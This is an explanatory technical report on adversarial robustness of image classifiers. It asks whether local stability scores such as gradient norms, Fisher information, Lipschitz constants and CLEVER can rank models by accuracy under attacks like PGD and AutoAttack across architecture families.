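# Does local stability under small input changes predict accuracy under adversarial attack across model families?

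## What is being claimed about stability and robust accuracy?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score for each class it has learned, such as cat, frog or truck. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Researchers have known since 2013 that changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice can give a wrong class the highest score. A picture altered to cause this error is an adversarial example, and a classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it still predicts the correct class for such pictures.

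Measuring a classifier's robustness means attacking it, which takes a lot of computation and some skill. Many papers therefore use local stability instead, which is how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. If small changes barely move the scores, an attacker limited to small changes should have difficulty changing the prediction. How well this reasoning holds depends on which classifiers are compared, and the hard case is comparing classifiers with very different designs.

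### Attacks and the accuracy that survives them

Testing stability under small input changes requires a definition of "small". *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model as the set of valid images whose distance from the original is at most ε. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and each value runs from 0 to 255. The attacker can therefore change all 3,072 values, each by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. Other tests use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, with ε = 0.5 on values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model that resists one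 kind of change may not resist another, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its threat model.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under every change that the threat model allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard of robust models, points out that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, people run an attack and measure the share of images still classified correctly. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, this figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

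The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point near it, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the threat model if it has strayed out. In symbols, one step is

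xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where y is the correct class, α the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and Π the pull back into the allowed region. Ten or twenty such steps are typical.

PGD can miss adversarial examples without any sign that it has failed. Croce and Hein trace many of these failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident. They propose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones could not break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and one of them uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the classifier's scores. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

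*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that, in the original tests, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 deterministic defences. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 in eight. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present it as the minimal test for a new defence. For one network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, Croce and colleagues got 18.5% with AutoAttack and then 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. Shortcuts that save compute usually change the result less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts AutoAttack's gradient steps from 100 to 40 and leaves out one of the four attacks, which raises the accuracies by only about 0.5% over the leaderboard's. Still, every study that correlates stability with "robust accuracy"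 is correlating it with accuracy under a particular attack.

Adversarial training uses PGD for defence. It minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each training image instead of the original, and PGD approximates that version afresh as training goes on. On Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 (a wide convolutional network) has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models on the same leaderboard, with average accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

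### Three versions of the claim

Some papers, such as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, define adversarial robustness as the stability of a model's prediction under small input perturbations. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead count an input as robust only if the prediction is both correct and stable. They call the share of inputs with stable predictions, right or wrong, perturbation stability (prediction stability in this report). They separate the two because a stable prediction can be wrong. For example, an untrained network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable, but on ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten. A link between stability and robust accuracy therefore has to be tested by experiment, and people have at least three different experiments in mind.

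The most modest claim concerns the inputs of a single model: where the output is less stable, an attack succeeds more easily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. When a classifier gives one class nearly all the probability, small input changes barely affect its output, but when the probability is split between classes, a small change can switch the predicted class. To test the claim, one measures a network's stability at each test image and checks which images the attack succeeds on. The weights, the training and the scale of the scores are the same for every image.

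A stronger claim is that among models that differ in only one respect, the more stable ones should be more robust. The models might share an architecture but differ in whether they were trained on adversarial examples, or in width, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. This claim dates back to at least 2015, when *Understanding Adversarial Training* presented adversarial training as a way to increase local stability. On CIFAR-10, its retrained networks correctly classify between 56% and 65% of a set of adversarial images. This is a weak test by current standards, because the images target the original network rather than the retrained ones.

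The strongest claim, which this report examines, is that a stability score ranks models by robust accuracy across architecture families. A family is a group of models with a common basic design. For example, residual convolutional networks pass small filters over the image and add each layer's result to its input, while vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Croce and colleagues come close to this claim in an appendix, where they plot robust accuracy against the local Lipschitz constant for models "not restricted to the same architecture" and report a clear relationship. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change in a small region around an input. But all the models in their collection at the time were ResNets and WideResNets of various depths and widths, which belong to the same family.

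Zhang and colleagues compare robustness across model families. They use upper bounds on how much each design can amplify a small input change to rank four models from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They call this order a trend and allow that trained networks may depart from it. They also propose using their measured score to compare architectures and select models. The score estimates how strongly the predicted probabilities react to the worst small change.

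Success with one model, or with two versions of one model, does not establish this last claim, because the scale of the scores can differ between models. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes their local Lipschitz constant ten times larger but leaves clean and robust accuracy unchanged, since the highest score stays the highest for every input. Within one model, this factor is the same for every input, so it does not affect comparisons between inputs. Two networks trained with the same recipe will often have similar scales, though this is not guaranteed, and similar scales are much less likely between a transformer and a convolutional network.

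Stability scores differ between model families, at least under milder disturbances. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures how consistently classifiers answer under ordinary changes such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, with no attacker involved. On CIFAR-10, three transformers score between 0.945 and 0.961, all above the four convolutional networks, which score between 0.911 and 0.936. The paper concludes that the values are "not comparable across architectures without qualification". The transformers may simply be better, but we cannot tell from the consistency score alone whether a model is better or its family has a higher baseline.

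### Why people want a substitute for attacks

The usual reason is computing time. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues wanted to evaluate more than 1,300 CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack took ten minutes per batch of images on one large network, a WideResNet-34-10, and they estimated that the whole collection would take at least a year on six GPUs, so they used ten-step PGD instead. Their estimate includes attacks on the training images, because they were studying the difference between robustness in training and in testing. The test set has 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, so measuring robust accuracy on it alone would take about a sixth as long, or about two months.

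The argument is weaker for a single model. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run on a modest amount of compute, and the RobustBench leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations in about its first year. A score that takes little compute is useful mainly when someone has to compare hundreds of candidates or wants to check a model repeatedly during training.

Stability scores can also be slow to compute. In Zhang and colleagues' timings on 500 images, the main version of their score took about 3.2 times as long as PGD on a ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long on a vision transformer. CLEVER, an older score based on the local Lipschitz constant, took less than a third of PGD's time on both. AutoAttack is much slower than plain PGD, so even the slower score may take less time than AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues also decided against scoring the hundreds of large models on RobustBench, which already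 have attack results, because the computation would be prohibitive.

Saving money is not the only reason to want a score that doesn't require an attack. An attack's result depends on its step size, loss and number of steps, and such a score would avoid those choices. It might also help explain why a model is weak, whereas an attack shows only that it is. Zhang and colleagues emphasize this explanatory use and say that their score is not meant to replace AutoAttack, but their impact statement also lists "reducing reliance on empirical adversarial testing" among the benefits. A score has to rank models correctly if people are going to skip tests because of it, though it can be useful for diagnosis even if it doesn't.

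### Ranking models, and predicting for a new one

Much of the evidence comes in the form of a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. Suppose four models have these (invented) values:

| Model | Local Lipschitz constant | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 58% |
| B | 35 | 52% |
| C | 50 | 55% |
| D | 90 | 41% |

Four models make six pairs. In every pair except B and C, the model with the lower constant, which is the more stable one, is also more robust. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, here 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. Correlating the raw constant with robust accuracy gives −0.67 from the same data, because a low constant means high stability. The sign in a published table therefore depends on whether higher values of the measure mean more or less stability. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the pairs agree,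 and a τ of 0 means that half do, as expected by chance.

A high τ is weaker evidence when it comes from only a few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those give a τ of 0.67 or more, so a score unrelated to robust accuracy would do this well one time in six. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of families on CIFAR-10 has only four networks. Kim and colleagues' 1,344 models give some 900,000 pairs, so a high τ is unlikely to arise by chance, but all of these models are residual networks of three sizes.

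τ compares only the order of the models in the table, not the distances between them, so even a high τ does not show that the constant can predict a new model's robust accuracy. If model D's robust accuracy fell from 41% to 5%, τ would stay at 0.67. Suppose a new model E, from another family, has a constant of 40. The table suggests a robust accuracy in the fifties, but only if the constant relates to robust accuracy in E's family as it does for the models in the table. To test this, one would fit the rule on some families, predict the robust accuracy of a family left out of the fitting, and then run the attacks. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) includes leave-one-family-out analyses of this kind in a study of how well classifiers handle shrunken images.

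The forecast would also have to be more accurate than a guess made without a stability score. On CIFAR-10, a reasonable guess for robust accuracy is close to 0% for a model with ordinary training and about 53%, Bunzel's average, for an adversarially trained one.

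## How is local stability measured?

Researchers compute local stability scores in at least seven ways. Point measures use only the slope of the model's output at the image itself. Searched measures use an optimiser to look for the allowed change that moves the output most. The optimiser may miss the worst change, so the result is a lower bound on the true maximum. Certified measures give a proven upper bound on how far any allowed change can move the output. Nearly all of these measures give one number per image, and a model's score is usually the average over hundreds or thousands of test images.

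### Why the norm has to match the attack

A classifier with two input values and two classes is enough to show how slope relates to robustness. Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other class, and suppose that

g(x) = w · x + b, with w = (3, 4).

At one input, g = 0.35. The prediction changes when g falls below zero, so an attacker has to lower g by 0.35. The gradient of g, which lists how fast g changes with each input value, is w at every input.

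An attacker limited in the ℓ2 norm does best by moving in the direction opposite to w. Each unit of distance lowers g by the gradient's ℓ2 norm, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the attacker reaches the class boundary at a distance of 0.35/5 = 0.07. An attacker limited in the ℓ∞ norm can change both values by the full ε. Lowering both by ε lowers g by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, where 7 is the gradient's ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), so the boundary is at ε = 0.35/7 = 0.05.

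In general, the ℓq norm of the gradient is the right measure of local sensitivity to an attack limited in the ℓp norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the same rule for the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To a first approximation, the worst ℓp change of size ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the loss gradient. The pixels' contributions add up because the attacker picks the sign of each change. With random noise they largely cancel, so noise-based measures need separate treatment.

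Measuring stability in the wrong norm can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier has w = (5.2, 0) and the same g = 0.35. Its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 5.2, so it is slightly less stable than the first classifier by that measure. This ranking is correct for an ℓ2 attack, because the second classifier's boundary is at a distance of 0.067 and the first's is at 0.07. But the second classifier's gradient also has an ℓ1 norm of 5.2, so its boundary is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.067, farther away than the first classifier's 0.05. Using the ℓ2 norm to predict the outcome of an ℓ∞ attack would therefore favor the wrong classifier.

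The ℓ1 norm is at most √2 times the ℓ2 norm for two input values, but up to 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, depending on how evenly the gradient spreads over the pixels. Substituting one norm for the other can therefore cause much larger errors on images. For example, the Fisher measure of Zhang and colleagues uses the ℓ2 norm, but they compare it with PGD at ε = 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ setting.

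### Measures taken at the image itself

The simplest measure is the norm of the input gradient, and a high value means an unstable output. The gradient can be that of the score difference g or of the loss. The loss version needs the true label, and it depends on the model's confidence as well as on the slope of its scores. In the two-class example, if the predicted class is correct and has probability p, the gradient norm of the usual loss is (1 − p) times that of g. The gradient of g has an ℓ1 norm of 7 both at the input with g = 0.35 and at another input with g = 5. The loss gradient has a norm of 2.9 at the first, where p is 0.587, but only 0.05 at the second, where p is 0.993.

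A gradient describes the output exactly only for infinitely small changes. Suppose a model has one input value and g = 0.35 at the image. If g stays flat until the input has risen by 0.01 and then falls with a slope of 20, the gradient at the image is zero, so the model looks perfectly stable. But raising the input by 0.03 lowers g by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, to −0.05, which flips the prediction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that such higher-order effects could dominate at realistic attack sizes, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term matters most for the networks they trained.

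The Fisher measure also looks only at the image itself, but it uses the predicted probabilities. If pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k, the Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ ∇log pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. The model's own probabilities supply the weights, so no true label is necessary. To see what F measures, suppose that a small change δ turns the probabilities p into p′. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/p′ₖ), is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For small δ it is approximately ½ δᵀF(x)δ. Among all changes of a given ℓ2 size, the one along F's leading eigenvector therefore moves the probabilities most. The score is the corresponding eigenvalue, which is F's spectral norm ‖F‖₂.

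With two classes, the spectral norm is p(1 − p) times the squared ℓ2 norm of g's gradient. This is 0.2425 × 25 = 6.06 at the input with g = 0.35, and 0.17 at the input with g = 5. The first input is 0.07 from the boundary and the second is 1.0 away, so the spectral norm correctly ranks the second input as safer, while the slope of g alone does not.

The approximation behind the score gets less accurate farther from the input. At the first input, the change that just reaches the boundary has a KL divergence of 0.0151, and the formula gives 0.0149. At the second input, the corresponding divergence is 0.65, but the formula gives 0.083, about an eighth of the true value.

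Zhang and colleagues average the single-image values into a model score in two ways. One score is the mean of ‖F‖₂, which is high for an unstable model, and the other is the mean of 1/‖F‖₂, which is high for a stable one. The two scores can rank models differently. With only the two inputs above as the test set, the uncertain input would contribute 97% of the first total and the confident input 97% of the second. On a real test set, a few very confident predictions could determine most of the second score.

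For a CIFAR-10 image, F is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, but its rank is at most 10, the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a 10 × 10 matrix with the same leading eigenvalue. They compute the eigenvalue directly, use power iteration (repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix until its direction settles), or take the largest value of zᵀFz/zᵀz over many random vectors z.

Another version of the measure works without access to the model's gradients. It queries the model at pairs of points on either side of the image and estimates slopes from the differences. Because it picks directions at random in the full pixel space, they almost never line up with the worst direction, and the values are far lower. For a ResNet18 on medical images, the gradient version gives 5.95 and the query version gives 0.0056, so a ranking of models should not mix the two.

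### Searching for the worst change

A search would catch the slope of 20 that the gradient at the image misses. The best-known searched measure is the empirical local Lipschitz constant of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*:

(1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖∞,

where f returns the model's outputs for all classes and the maximum runs over every xᵢ′ within ℓ∞ distance ε of the image xᵢ. The procedure resembles PGD, except that it climbs this ratio instead of the loss. Yang and colleagues take ten steps of size ε/5. The formula contains no labels, and a high value means an unstable model.

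This formula compares only the original image with other points in the region. Some papers instead compare any two points in the region, which gives the steepest slope anywhere in it, and also call the result the local Lipschitz constant. In the example with the flat stretch, with ε = 0.03, the largest ratio measured from the image is 0.4/0.03 = 13.3, but the steepest slope in the region is 20.

Maximum KL divergence replaces the ratio with the KL divergence between the probabilities at the original image and those at the changed one. Again the search needs gradients but no labels, and a high value means an unstable model. Because the search evaluates changes of size ε directly, it does not rely on the Fisher measure's small-change approximation. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Wu and colleagues use throughout their experiments, keeps predictions stable by adding a KL penalty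 to the training loss that is nearly the same as this measure. TRADES models may therefore do better on it than their robust accuracy warrants.

Prediction stability is the share of images that keep their predicted class under small input changes. To estimate it, one attacks the model's own prediction instead of the true label and counts the images on which the attack fails. A high value means a stable model. Because prediction stability depends only on the predicted class, multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged but changes the other searched measures and both point measures.

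Measuring prediction stability requires an attack as strong as the one for robust accuracy. Once someone has run a good attack on every test image, they can get robust accuracy by comparing the results with the labels, which takes almost no extra computation. Measuring prediction stability therefore saves no computation, though it is useful for working out why a model is weak.

If the optimiser misses the worst input change, the estimates of the Lipschitz constant and KL divergence are too low and the estimate of prediction stability is too high. These errors always make the model look more stable than it is.

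### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which aims to avoid both the search and its dependence on a particular attack. It estimates a distance from the image within which no attack can change the prediction. Suppose that g is the predicted class's score minus that of another class j, and that g never changes faster than L near the image. An attacker then has to move the image by at least g/L for class j to overtake the predicted class. We can compute g directly from the model's outputs, but L is harder to estimate because it is the largest norm that the gradient of g reaches anywhere in a ball of radius R around the image.

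Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient norm of g at each, and keep the largest. They repeat this 500 times. The largest of the 500 maxima would probably underestimate L, because the samples are unlikely to include the steepest point in the ball. Weng and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. According to a classical theorem, such maxima, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. Because g has a largest slope, they choose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end. They fit this distribution to the 500 maxima and take its upper end as the estimate of L.

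The score for class j is the smaller of g/L and R. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library that includes CLEVER, explains that the score is capped at R because the estimate of L may not hold outside the ball. The image's score is the lowest score over all classes except the predicted one. It is a distance, so a high value means a robust prediction, and rescaling the model's outputs has no effect because g and L grow together. The calculation starts from the predicted class and needs no true label, though Weng and colleagues left out misclassified images.

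For the linear classifier, CLEVER gives the exact distances to the boundary, 0.07 in ℓ2 and 0.05 in ℓ∞. For the model with the flat stretch, it gives 0.35/20 = 0.0175 even with a perfect estimate of L, but the boundary is at 0.0275. The formula applies the steepest slope to the whole path, so it underestimates the distance when the slope varies.

Underestimating L makes the estimated safe distance too large. A true safe distance cannot exceed the size of a successful attack, but CLEVER scores sometimes do. When attacks aimed at the least likely class, Weng and colleagues found that the ℓ2 score exceeded the size of a successful attack for 25% of images on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network. The share was at most 4% for MobileNet and ResNet-50. The score therefore does not guarantee a safe distance, and its accuracy differs between architectures.

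In ℓ∞, no score exceeded the size of a successful attack on these three networks, but the scores were generally much lower. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the average score against attacks aiming at any wrong class was 0.002, while the better of two attacks needed an average change of 0.018. Weng and colleagues suggest that such a gap may point to a stronger attack that nobody has tried. A score that is too low would produce the same gap, and their choice of radius makes this likely. They set R = 5, but no ℓ∞ change to a valid image in their experiments can exceed 1. Even in ℓ2, the better attack on this network needed an average distance of only 0.195, so most of the ball of radius 5 is much farther from the image than an attack needs to go.

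CLEVER also needs informative gradients, which models with gradient masking do not provide. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a workaround for models that apply a non-differentiable transformation to the input.

### Proving an upper bound

A certified bound cannot underestimate the slope. The crudest way to get one is to multiply the largest amplifications that each layer can cause. The result holds for every input, but it assumes that a single change can cause the largest amplification in all layers at once. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical ranking of four models uses such products in an upper bound on the Fisher score, max pₖ(1 − pₖ)‖J‖₂², where J is the matrix of slopes of every class score with respect to every pixel.

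That bound is too small by a factor of 2. The same paper includes the factor in its list of component norms, which agrees with a result in another paper. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½, the value of 2p(1 − p) at p = ½. The error does not affect the order of the four models, because the factor is the same for all of them.

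*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gets much tighter bounds by using information about the region around the image. The method is easiest to follow for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Each unit's slope is therefore 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its input. The method first bounds the input of every unit over all allowed changes to the image. The slope is known if the sign cannot change; otherwise the method allows any slope from 0 to 1. It then works backwards through the network with the chain rule, replacing each uncertain term with straight lines that enclose it, to get an upper bound on the slope of the whole network. When time permits, it splits an uncertain unit into a positive and a negative case, bounds each separately and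 keeps the larger result.

On a tiny network with 16 inputs and 32 units per layer, an exact method gives a local constant of 12.13. Shi and colleagues' bound is 12.28 without any splitting, and the product of layer norms is 24.31. At 64 units per layer, the exact method fails to finish within 1,000 seconds. On image networks, the bounds grow very quickly:

| CIFAR-10 network | Product of layer norms | Shi and colleagues' bound | Time |
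| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 layers | 1.7 million | 18,638 | 11 s |
| 6 layers | 365 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |

A bound of 1.05 million means that a change of 8/255 could move a class score by up to about 33,000, so the bound is too loose to be informative about an attack. The true constants are probably far lower. The least stable CIFAR-10 network tested by Yang and colleagues had an empirical constant of 426, though that was a different network and the constant used a different output norm. Yang and colleagues add up the changes in all ten class outputs, while Shi and colleagues take only the largest. Summing could make the constant up to ten times as large for the same network and region, so the difference in norms cannot explain why Shi and colleagues' certified constants are so much higher.

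Loose bounds are a particular problem when comparing models. From the four-layer to the six-layer network, the product of layer norms grows 214-fold, but Shi and colleagues' bound grows only 56-fold. Both are valid upper bounds for the same two networks, so at least part of the 214-fold increase comes from the method, and part of the 56-fold increase may too. If depth alone has this effect, differences in certified bounds between a convolutional network and a transformer could largely reflect how well the bounding method suits each design.

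### What the measures cost

Most of these measures spend their time computing gradients, so the number of gradients is a rough guide to their cost. For one CIFAR-10 image:

| Measure | A high value means | True label needed? | Main computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input-gradient norm | Unstable | Only for the loss version | 1 gradient |
| Fisher spectral norm | Unstable | No | 10 gradients, one per class |
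| Empirical local Lipschitz constant | Unstable | No | 10 search steps |
| Maximum KL divergence | Unstable | No | A similar search |
| Prediction stability | Stable | No | A full attack |
| CLEVER | Stable | No | 4.6 million gradients |
| Certified Lipschitz bound | Unstable | No | 11 to 30 seconds on small networks |

At 11 seconds per image, computing the certified bound for all 10,000 test images would take about 31 hours, even on a network far smaller than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

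The Fisher measure needs one gradient per class for each image, so it takes longer to compute when there are more classes. It was slower than PGD in timings on CIFAR-100, where it needs 100 gradients per image and PGD takes 20 steps. It might well be faster than PGD on CIFAR-10, but would probably be much slower on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

CLEVER computes 500 × 1,024 gradients for each of the nine other classes. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found it much faster than PGD, probably because they timed a different quantity. Their appendix simplifies CLEVER to the gradient norm of g at the image, without dividing g by it. This version needs very few gradients, but it reverses the direction of the score, so a low value means a robust model. "CLEVER" in a results table can therefore refer to either quantity, and a positive correlation with robust accuracy would support the original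 score as a measure of robustness but count against the simplified one.

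## What does local stability guarantee, and what does it leave out?

If a prediction stays the same under every change the threat model allows, no allowed attack can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This follows from the definitions, but it covers only images the model already classifies correctly. Gradients and Lipschitz constants guarantee less because they describe how fast the scores change, and whether a prediction flips also depends on how far apart the scores are.

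### Stable and correct

Wu and colleagues start from an identity: an input is robust exactly when the model classifies it correctly and the prediction is stable. Let A be a model's clean accuracy, S its prediction stability and R its robust accuracy, all for the same images and the same threat model. Then

R = S × P(correct | stable),

where the second factor is the share of stable predictions that are correct. Finding that factor requires labels, so S alone does not determine R.

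A and S together put limits on R. Robust accuracy cannot exceed either of them, because every robust input is both correct and stable. For the lower limit, count the failures. A share 1 − A of the inputs is misclassified and a share 1 − S is unstable, so at most (1 − A) + (1 − S) of them can fail to be robust. Therefore

max(0, A + S − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(A, S).

A model with A = 0.85 and S = 0.60 has a robust accuracy R between 0.45 and 0.60. R is 0.60 if every stable prediction is correct and 0.45 if every mistake is stable. If correctness and stability were independent, R would be 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51. The true value is probably higher because mistakes are likely to be near a class boundary more often than correct answers are, but the definitions don't require this.

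We can also use these limits to tell when stability is enough to rank two models. The first model's robust accuracy is at least S₁ − (1 − A₁), and the second's is at most S₂. So if the first model's lead in stability (S₁ − S₂) is larger than its clean error rate (1 − A₁), it has higher robust accuracy, however accurate the second is.

An adversarially trained network easily passes this test when compared with an ordinary one. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard has zero robust accuracy, so only its incorrect predictions, 5.22% of the total, can be stable. A model with the leaderboard's average robust accuracy of 53.44% has at least 53.44% stable predictions, so it leads by at least 48 points. If its clean accuracy is also average, its error rate is about 12.5%, well below that lead. When the stability of two adversarially trained models differs by five points, the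 limits usually don't show which has higher robust accuracy.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019), which introduced TRADES, instead splits robust error, 1 − R, into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The two add up exactly to robust error because boundary error excludes unstable inputs that the model already gets wrong, but calculating them requires labels.

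In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that gets every label right has a boundary within ε of every input, so its stability and robust accuracy are both zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" has perfect stability and is right half the time, so its robust accuracy is 50%. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a constant classifier's robust accuracy would be only 10%.

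### The margin condition

The reasoning behind CLEVER gives a guarantee if the bound on the slope is certain rather than estimated. Let gⱼ be the predicted class's lead over class j, and Lⱼ the fastest rate at which gⱼ changes anywhere within ε of the image x. Then for every allowed change δ,

gⱼ(x + δ) ≥ gⱼ(x) − Lⱼε.

No other class can overtake the predicted one while the right-hand side is positive for all of them, so the prediction is stable whenever

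minⱼ gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ > ε.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a condition of this kind for classifiers with differentiable scores. Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks, whose scores are not differentiable everywhere.

The constant has to hold throughout the region, and a larger region may include steeper slopes, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the radius that gives the largest guaranteed distance. A global constant, which holds for the whole input space, would also be valid, but they point out that it suits good classifiers poorly. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes, where there are few images, and the global constant reflects only those sharp changes. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the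 global ones.

For a linear classifier, the condition gives the exact distance to the boundary, which is the margin divided by L. A low L is therefore not enough for robustness if the margin is also small. A linear model with L = 2 and a margin of 0.1 at some image has its boundary 0.1/2 = 0.05 away. Another with L = 10 and a margin of 1 at that image has its boundary 1/10 = 0.1 away. An attacker with ε = 0.08 can fool the first model but not the second, although the first model's L is five times smaller.

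Averaging over images loses more information. Suppose two models each have a margin of 0.5 on two test images and are linear around both. The first model's constants are 10 and 10, and the second's are 1 and 19, so both average 10. At ε = 8/255, a margin of 0.5 is safe only if the constant is below about 15.9. The first model therefore has 100% robust accuracy, while the second has 50% because it fails on the image where its constant is 19.

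Averaging the safe distances themselves does not solve this. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, study two-class networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so the size of the output is a safe distance. They average this distance over the inputs, counting it as negative where the prediction is wrong. For some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every classifier that maximizes this average is barely more accurate than guessing. Robust accuracy counts the images whose safe distance exceeds ε, whereas the average also rises when images that were already safe gain extra distance.

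A large margin is also no guarantee without a bound on the slope. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant around a point, however large its margin and however small its loss there. They take this as a reason to examine the area around each training image. However, the theorem does not show that such a point is vulnerable, since a large enough margin can offset a steep slope.

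An image that fails the margin condition may still be safe, so *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) combines the condition with attacks. The share of images that are classified correctly and meet the condition is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *LiST* uses a single constant L for the whole vector of scores, measured in the ℓ2 norm, which gives a safe distance of margin/(√2 L). The factor √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. If L measures the largest change in any single score, the factor is 2, so the same value of L can require different margins in different papers to guarantee the same safe distance.

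For deep networks, the lower bound may be too small to be useful. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, 2026) proves that normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, can make its Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix amplifies its input and the activations are linear. Dividing an ordinary margin by such a large constant gives a guaranteed safe distance close to zero, whether or not an attack would succeed.

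### The scale of the scores

Multiplying a model's scores by a positive factor c changes its Lipschitz constant but not its robust accuracy. The margin condition also stays the same, because c multiplies every gⱼ and every Lⱼ and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. One could therefore put a set of models in any order of Lipschitz constant by choosing a factor to scale each model's scores. They also prove that almost any two-class decision rule, robust or fragile, has a score function whose slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere, so a low constant doesn't limit how complicated a decision boundary can be. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

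Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training can improve robustness. A network can normally lower the usual loss just by enlarging its scores, which makes it more confident. When the constant is limited, the network has to move the boundary away from the training images to get larger margins. Chiron and colleagues also distinguish this from rescaling a finished network, which cannot improve its robustness. A method that lowers the constant may therefore produce robust models, even though the constant is a poor way to rank models that other people have trained.

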